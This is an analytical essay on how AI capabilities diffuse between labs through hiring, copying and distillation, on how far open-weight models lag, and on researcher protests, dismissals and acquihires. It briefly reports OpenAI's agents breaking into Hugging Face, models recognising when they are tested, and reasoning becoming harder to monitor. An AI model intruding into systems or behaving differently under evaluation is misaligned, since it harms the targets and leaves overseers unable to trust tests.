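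People who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral. But junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Ho thinks this partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A large company can also hire a whole team at once. Employees may legally take their skills with them but not their employer's secrets. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

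Rivals can also reconstruct a method from public hints. In 2020, DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 program predicted protein shapes far better than earlier methods. Outsiders knew the broad design, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which used perhaps half the training compute and scored about 80 percent on one accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team published on the same day DeepMind released its method.

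Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. Ho has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than two weeks.

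Distillation lets a developer gain some of a stronger model's ability without learning how that model works. The stronger model's owner has more control over distillation than an inventor has over a published idea, because the owner can decide who gets to use the model.

### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Ho asks whether these routes let a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ideas that spread between labs help a smaller lab catch up only if it gains more from them than larger labs do. If a new method doubles every lab's efficiency, a tenfold gap in effective compute remains tenfold.

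Ho sees no reason to expect smaller labs to innovate faster than larger ones. Smaller labs might have better ideas, because a shortage of chips forces them to look for savings. Their training runs are also smaller, so they lose less when a risky method fails. But larger labs can run more experiments, and they gain more from improvements that depend on scale. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

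Copying helps more, but it takes time. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would keep making progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could learn everything they needed by copying. Large labs also copy small ones, especially when the small ones publish their weights.

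Ho considers distillation the most promising of the three. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives each model's active weights (those it uses for any one word) and its scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Active weights | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) |
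|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion model keeps most of R1's ability with well under half the active weights, while the smallest loses more than half of its score on both tests. Gains on particular tests can mislead, so Ho also looked for evidence across many tests. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

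Ho guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distilled models may look better on benchmarks than in use, and leading labs can keep their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers. Smaller labs probably also need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of task. Still, Ho doesn't rule out that a smaller lab could catch up through another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

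### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how many months a follower is behind by finding the older leading model that its new model matches. Many of the followers are Chinese, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

From January to about May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

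CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave them 70 short security tasks and a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network it matched those released just under seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

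*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares how long open models took to catch up in three periods. It reports that they needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many people regard as the first reliable agent, and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. It concludes that the time to catch up has halved in each period.

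| Measured by | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 |
| AISI | Open-weight models on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models on agent benchmarks, 2026 | 4.8–6 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own technical report suggests. Followers can train for well-known public benchmarks, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. The open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

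Release dates also understate how far ahead the leading labs are. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, so a rival that matched it eight months after release was well over a year behind OpenAI's researchers.

Forecasts made in late 2026 differ on whether China is closing its AI gap with the US. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A few weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Both could be true, because a percentage gap in test scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

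### Why leaders can stay ahead while followers catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread quickly without the leaders losing their lead. Cheaper chips and better algorithms both lower the cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

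Falling training costs have two effects. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the richest lab, gets a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of developer: large investors pushing the frontier, companies with smaller but still substantial budgets, and individuals or academics with little compute. They assume that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods.

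Suppose these developers have 100, 10 and 1 units of training compute, and a capability such as finding serious software flaws takes 100 units with today's methods. If efficiency triples each year, their effective compute grows as follows.

| Year | Large lab | Mid-sized company | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 | 27 |
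| 4 | 8,100 | 810 | 81 |
| 5 | 24,300 | 2,430 | 243 |

The large lab can find those software flaws immediately, the mid-sized company after about 2.1 years and the small team after about 4.2. But the large lab always has ten times the company's effective compute, so by the time the company can find them, the lab is working on problems that take 1,000 units.

The delay follows a simple formula. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year for both, then:

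delay in years = ln R / ln G

In reality, budgets grow too. With training compute rising fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, G is 15. With Ho's guess of tenfold for algorithms, G is 50.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay with a tenfold compute gap | Delay with a threefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (constant budgets) | 25 months | 12 months |
| 15 times | 10 months | 5 months |
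| 50 times | 7 months | 3 months |

Most of the measured lags fall between three and ten months, about what one would expect if followers have a tenth of the compute and distillation makes up some of the difference. The match is loose because R and G are both uncertain. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch AI's index.

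Lags can also shrink because progress speeds up, which raises G in the formula and shortens the delay even if the compute gap stays the same. Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so the lag in months falls by almost half for a follower that stays the same number of points behind. Open models may therefore be matching each past model sooner without getting any closer to the current best one.

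Pilz and colleagues describe some exceptions. If a task has a performance ceiling, leaders stop gaining from extra compute and followers catch up, as happened with recognising handwritten digits. In zero-sum competition, such as algorithmic trading, a tiny lead can be worth a great deal. Leaders have also widened the gap by raising their spending faster than smaller developers and keeping some advances secret. Publishing a model's weights narrows it, because everyone gets the capability at once.

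### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax among the companies, and dates the alleged activity from late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, that these companies extract restricted capabilities and so keep closing the gap without paying for the research and compute that frontier models require.

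Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. That month China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*.

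People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI models catch up with US ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes one US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. This finding shows that the practice is common, but not how much of any model's ability comes from it.

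Ho's estimate suggests that distillation helps a follower a lot but isn't enough for it to keep up. If distillation shrinks a tenfold gap to a threefold one, the formula gives a delay of five months instead of ten when effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The follower still needs to increase its own compute and improve its methods, or it will fall further behind every year. MiniMax's heavy research spending also fits poorly with the idea that the accused companies avoid the cost of research, although some of that money went to making synthetic data, which can include distillation.

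Each government has reasons to prefer its own account of why the gap narrowed. If distillation is most of the explanation, the case for restricting access to American models is stronger, while Chinese companies would like credit for their own engineering. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that used o1's answers to train a Qwen model warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on more advanced companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not stay competitive as companies get better at detecting distillation.

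Distillation makes it somewhat less effective for a chip supplier to cut off a lab. A lab that can train on the outputs of a rival's model needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability, although it still needs some.

### Refusals, restraint and safety methods

How long a researcher can delay an idea by refusing to develop it depends on whether anyone else has it. If the idea is already public, or a rival has shown that it works, refusing delays the lab by months at most. If nobody else has thought of it, the delay could be longer. Kaplan's flawed scaling recipe, for example, went uncorrected for about two years, until DeepMind fixed it. Delaying dangerous work is most valuable when others use the time to prepare.

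When a lab holds back a model, its closest competitors may not be far behind, since OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released models about every 51 days on average. Open-weight developers take longer, lagging by four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models have a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It cautions that the same lag may not apply to the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

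Withholding a model delays rivals longer than keeping its recipe secret, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. But the lab loses revenue, and outsiders can't use the model for defence. Pilz and colleagues add that if the leading labs slow down for safety while others carry on, their lead shrinks, and so does their ability to defend against weaker but dangerous models. Even if a lab correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, falling costs will eventually let somebody else build one. Pilz and colleagues therefore want leading labs to tell governments early about dangerous capabilities, so that society has as long as possible to prepare.

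Safety methods can spread through papers and job moves, as other ideas do. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want. The method became standard across the industry, in large part because it made chatbots more useful. Rivals have less reason to copy a safety method that only adds cost or delays a release. Publishing such a method may not be enough to make it spread unless customers or regulators demand it.

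Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a poor way to spread safety. Much of a closed model's protection comes from outside the model, from software that monitors requests and staff who ban abusive users, so a developer who distills the model doesn't get those protections. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much once its weights are public, because users can often undo that training. AISI found that the safeguards in recent open-weight models barely hindered its hacking tests.

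## What researchers have achieved by protesting and leaving

Refusing to develop an idea usually delays it by a few months. Withdrawing labour could hurt a lab much more, and staff at the frontier labs have threatened it or hinted at it several times since 2023.

| Case | Demand | Who took part | What they could withhold | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Reinstate the chief executive, replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Nearly all the company's labour | The chief executive returned and most directors left |
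| OpenAI safety resignations, 2024 | Promised compute, freedom to criticise | Leaders and members of safety teams | Safety research, their silence | OpenAI closed the team but dropped its gag terms |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse two military uses of AI | Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees | Labour, though they made no threat | Altman endorsed the limits, and OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract |
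| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government work on ways to slow AI | More than 1,200 lab employees, including executives | Labour, though they made no threat | Lab leaders called for a slower pace |
| OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | Outside auditors, models people can monitor, open debate | Three dismissed safety researchers | Almost nothing by then | OpenAI defended the dismissals |

### The 2023 revolt at OpenAI

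In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors or staff. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit the same day. According to The Verge's *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023), research director Jakub Pachocki, longtime researcher Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who ran the evaluation of AI risks, resigned too.

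Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 employees had signed a letter telling the board to reinstate him and Brockman and then resign. They warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had backed the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days of being dismissed.

The threat was credible because leaving was nearly as good for the staff as staying. They would have kept their colleagues and their boss, and Microsoft offered to match their pay. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's chips and had rights to use its technology. The board faced running a company with almost no employees. In the earlier bargaining example, the team could earn 20 elsewhere and the lab was worth 40 without it. If those figures were 80 and 5, the surplus would be 100 − 5 − 80 = 15, and the team would get its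 80 plus half the surplus, or 87.5 of the 100.

But Microsoft made that outside option possible. Seven hundred people can't move together unless somebody has the chips and money to employ them as a group, so the revolt is evidence of a compute holder's power as well as the staff's.

The protest by OpenAI's staff is weaker evidence that researchers will use their power for safety. The staff wanted the dismissed chief executive back, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The outcome also weakened a check on the company. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors focused on the safety of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, lost their seats. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a deal that would have let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. A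 demand to delay a product, by contrast, would usually set employees' financial interests against their principles.

### Safety researchers leave OpenAI

A clearer test came in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When the team was new, in July 2023, OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI*, Leike complained that the company had deprived the team of resources and broken that promise.

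Safety researchers could not make OpenAI honour its commitment to a fixed share of compute, the kind of term they would bargain for. They could only respond by stopping their safety research, which OpenAI did not need for its next product. OpenAI closed the team and set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its own directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of people working on long-term safety there fell from about 30 to about 16 by August. OpenAI released o1 the next month.

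Researchers who left had more success with employment terms. OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After this became public, Altman promised a fix, and the company wrote to former employees to release them from the agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to stop banning criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail. Granting these requests would take far less from a lab than giving up a fifth of its chips.

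### Refusing military work

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse as well and to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The employees needed both companies to agree, because the government could take its contract to whichever lab gave in.

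The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers of the open letter from OpenAI and 175 from Google in the first days. It also reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had sent the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, a separate letter asking for the same limits. By March the open letter had nearly 900 signers, according to Fortune (2026). Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft wrote a parallel letter.

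The signers quickly got the statement they wanted. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman endorsed Anthropic's two limits while staff were signing. OpenAI proposed to enforce the limits by keeping its models in the cloud rather than in weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the government used the models.

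The researchers did not get a joint refusal. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own contract. People disagreed about whether that contract preserved the limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the dispute. Some employees of rival labs later backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

Similarly, in 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, but other contractors, including Palantir, carried on the work. In both cases staff had more influence over what their own company did or said than over whether the government found a supplier.

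### Asking the government to prepare a slowdown

Lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest joint action so far, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools a deliberate slowdown would need, and made no demand of the labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

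The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. The figures appear in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are a rough guide to how much a walkout by the signers would hurt. If the signers were spread evenly through OpenAI's research staff, losing 3.3 percent of that staff would cut research output by less than 2 percent, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weight on compute and labour. The true loss would probably be larger, because the headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, and the signers included a disproportionate number of senior researchers.

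But nobody threatened a walkout, and the employers agreed with the request. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, seven weeks before the letter. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence of what many lab employees believe, but it does not show that they could get an unwilling employer to act.

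Executives went further in September. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On the same day, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, the kind of concrete safety term researchers had wanted for years. It's hard to know how much the letter contributed. The Hugging Face breach explains these moves at least as well, and Altman had already said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

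The letter's actual addressee was slower to respond. Two days after the executives' statements, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called a consensus on federal AI rules almost unimaginable that year. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials saw AI executives as a political liability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still pleading for strict limits in December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

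### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use, and had coined the term "pacing", which the July signers adopted.

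OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

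The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason, given orally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said the company cited access to an executive's email, but that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when asked. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

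In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's written reasoning, which may stop revealing what the model is doing. They denied leaking a story about a less monitorable model to the press.

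Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed its evidence and the researchers have given only their own version. Either way, the dismissals make it riskier for other employees to work with people outside the company. Balesni had been organising commitments between labs to keep their models monitorable, and according to the letter, directors and senior executives knew about it. Researchers at rival labs need this kind of contact to reach any agreement, but an employer's confidentiality rules can make it a reason for dismissal.

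### What safety researchers have to bargain with

Capability researchers, who make models more powerful, can slow a lab's next product by leaving. OpenAI's experience in 2024 suggests that safety researchers usually can't. Suppose a lab is worth 100 with its safety team and 98 without it, and the team could earn 1 elsewhere. The surplus from keeping the team is 100 − 98 − 1 = 1. If the team accepts pay of 1, the lab would do better without it once safety terms cost more than 1. In the original example, where the lab was worth 40 without the team, the team could win terms costing up to 40.

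The 98 is invented and may be too high. An accident like the Hugging Face breach can interrupt training, anger governments and scare customers, so preventing one is worth a lot. But this benefit is uncertain and comes later, while the chips a safety team uses are unavailable for other work now.

Labs can also reassign safety staff without much disruption. OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team in early 2026 and transferred its members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding that team and said that research leaders in each risk area report to the head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

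The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows that the two kinds of researcher aren't sharply divided. Brandom (2026) reports in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* that Anthropic has kept hiring alignment researchers from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, who led safety research there. This suggests that Anthropic sees some value in their work.

Safety researchers may also have indirect leverage, if capability researchers care enough about safety that they would actually leave a lab that neglected it. A law requiring a safety case before a model's release could give safety researchers leverage of their own, because the people able to write a convincing case would be as necessary to a release as the people who train the model.

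### Why collective action is hard

Employees at frontier labs receive much of their pay as shares that vest in instalments while they stay. Someone with $8 million of shares vesting evenly over four years who quits after 18 months gives up $5 million. In July 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become extremely rich and were already looking for causes to give money to, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. A new hire with mostly unvested shares has a strong reason to stay quiet, while an early employee who has sold $20 million of stock can afford to leave on principle.

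A rival lab can offer its own grant to replace the shares a researcher loses by quitting. That makes leaving cheaper, but the easiest move is then to another frontier lab. Employers can also hire from rivals to replace the people who leave. In January 2026 OpenAI hired three senior people at once from Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Brandom reports that two more were expected to follow.

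Employees also want different things. Among OpenAI's signers of "Pacing the Frontier", Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary, while another signer opposed any stop. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, talked to many signers and said they did not want a pause.

The signers could all support the letter because it asked only for the option to slow down. Thezvi admires it for going about as far as he thinks a letter could while still attracting so many prominent signers. Nate Soares, of MIRI, objected that it played down the chance that AI destroys civilisation. The two largely agree that a stronger demand would have had fewer supporters and a weaker threat behind it.

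Fear of retaliation adds to the problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signers as copied on the day of publication, when 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous, although the letter had their employers' support. An anonymous signature shows that someone agrees, but colleagues deciding whether to walk out can't count on a person they can't identify. The OpenAI revolt avoided this difficulty because nearly everybody signed within days, so each additional signer took little risk. Antitrust law is another obstacle to coordinated slowdowns by companies, as OpenAI's Geoff Penington pointed out when signing.

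### Moving to another lab, or starting one

Retention figures show that researchers leave, and that they favour some labs over others. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Anthropic's safety reputation probably explains part of this, but its fast-rising share price or its management might too. The figures predate the biggest hiring battles and share sales.

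Resignations over principle are easier to identify. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February, some with public farewells. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to 10News, the letter also described how hard it was to ensure that an organisation's values governed its actions. Such departures can inform the public, but there is little sign that they have delayed a model.

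Founding a company has had larger effects. Researchers who left OpenAI, citing concerns about governance, founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied further scaling to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted frameworks of their own. Few researchers have changed the industry's practice as much by staying and arguing. Sutskever also started a company, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving OpenAI.

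Researchers who found a lab set their own safety terms instead of bargaining for them, but they also face the pressures of competing. Anthropic needed outside money and chips to compete, and its entry added another strong competitor to the race its founders worried about. In early 2026 it removed a provision from its safety policy requiring it to pause under certain conditions. Founders whose main complaint was a shortage of chips for their research can also find investors quickly, so a new lab isn't necessarily a safer one.

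### Is the window closing?

The Brookings essay makes the strongest case that researchers hold the power. According to the essay, AI staff regularly do things that few other tech workers do, such as resisting military contracts, asking the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer and forcing executives to create oversight bodies. It also cites the 2023 revolt and reports that lab executives privately agree that their staff are powerful. To make this power last, it recommends measures such as an employee representative on the board and works councils, the elected staff bodies that advise management in some countries.

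The essay concedes that staff have to organise to use their power, and that labs replace people who resign, often with others who think alike. Its most dramatic example is the 2023 revolt, in which employees and their chief executive wanted the same thing. None of the 2026 letters included a request for a board seat or a works council, either of which would have given employees a say in later disputes without a new threat each time.

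A pessimistic essay written soon after the February letter estimated that advocates of AI safety had about twelve months left to influence the labs. It argued that labs that moved quickly had won customers, and that safety had come to look like a burden on the product. In its view, researchers' threat to leave was the last real constraint on the labs, and it would work only while the labs couldn't replace them. The essay supposed that AI could already do 40 percent of a junior safety researcher's work, with the share rising every year, and guessed that safety talent would stay scarce for only another 12 to 18 months. Stock market listings would then make the labs answer to public investors. The essay treated the Pentagon dispute as the best chance staff would get, because the moral question was simple and they had support across companies, but noted that OpenAI still took the contract.

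The essay's weak point is its timetable. It also argues that safety research is unusually hard to automate, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and people must therefore check the results. If so, safety researchers should stay scarce for longer than the essay predicts. Its conclusion would still follow if labs were willing to release models without that checking, but then the problem would be the labs' indifference to safety work, and automation would matter much less.

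One reader objected that the essay lumped different things together under "safety" and never justified its figure of twelve months. The author replied that the figure was a rough gauge, chosen mainly because both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading toward stock market listings. Another reader thought staff had other kinds of power, such as talking to journalists or advising law firms that sue AI companies, but later stopped recommending such tactics. These tactics put pressure on a lab from outside, so they don't depend on the employee being hard to replace.

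One commenter replied, more basically, that scarcity never gave safety researchers leverage, because investors don't care about their output. If labs fund safety research mainly to keep star capability researchers happy, automating it changes little. Labour's bargaining position would change only when AI could replace the stars, and by then, the commenter argued, safety would already have to be solved.

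Events since then support parts of both views. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, within the twelve months. Cross-company support did not peak in February, since the July letter drew more signers, but the July signers asked less of their employers. As the earlier evidence on automation showed, researchers at the leading labs still direct the agents and judge their results, so a large group of them could do serious damage by leaving. None of the actions since 2023 has included a mass threat by capability researchers to quit over a safety decision, which would test their leverage most directly.

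## Reverse acquihires and what their prices show

Protests and resignations are limited evidence of how badly labs need researchers, because staff have rarely threatened to withhold their work over safety. Prices might be better evidence. Since 2024, large technology companies have paid hundreds of millions, and more recently billions, of dollars in deals that moved a startup's leading people to a new employer. Most of these deals are reverse acquihires, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. The sums pay for several things besides the people, so they don't on their own show that people with ideas are the scarce input in AI.

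### How the deal works

In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made a deal of this kind with Poolside, a startup that trained models to write code. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) gives the terms from a letter Poolside sent its investors.

Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license the software that Poolside used to build its models. The license is non-exclusive, so Poolside keeps the software and may license it to others. Nvidia is also offering jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff. *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (Kwon, 2026) reports that they will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027, so they will be paid much as if they had sold the company. Poolside will be smaller but will keep its three founders. Nvidia is investing $1 billion in it, at a valuation of $12 billion before the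 new money. In a letter, Poolside says that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire".

Poolside is unusual in keeping its founders, who usually leave first in these deals. In December 2025, Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for running AI models and is unrelated to xAI's Grok. Nvidia hired the founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives, while Groq appointed a new chief executive and kept its cloud business going. ProMarket calls this a "quasi-merger", because the buyer gets the senior people and the technology but the startup survives.

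### Why it can avoid merger review

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the US antitrust agencies before completing them. The agencies can then investigate and sue to block the deal. Hiring people is not an acquisition, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that a non-exclusive license does not transfer control of the company that grants it. On paper, a buyer that hires a company's staff and licenses its technology this way has nothing to report.

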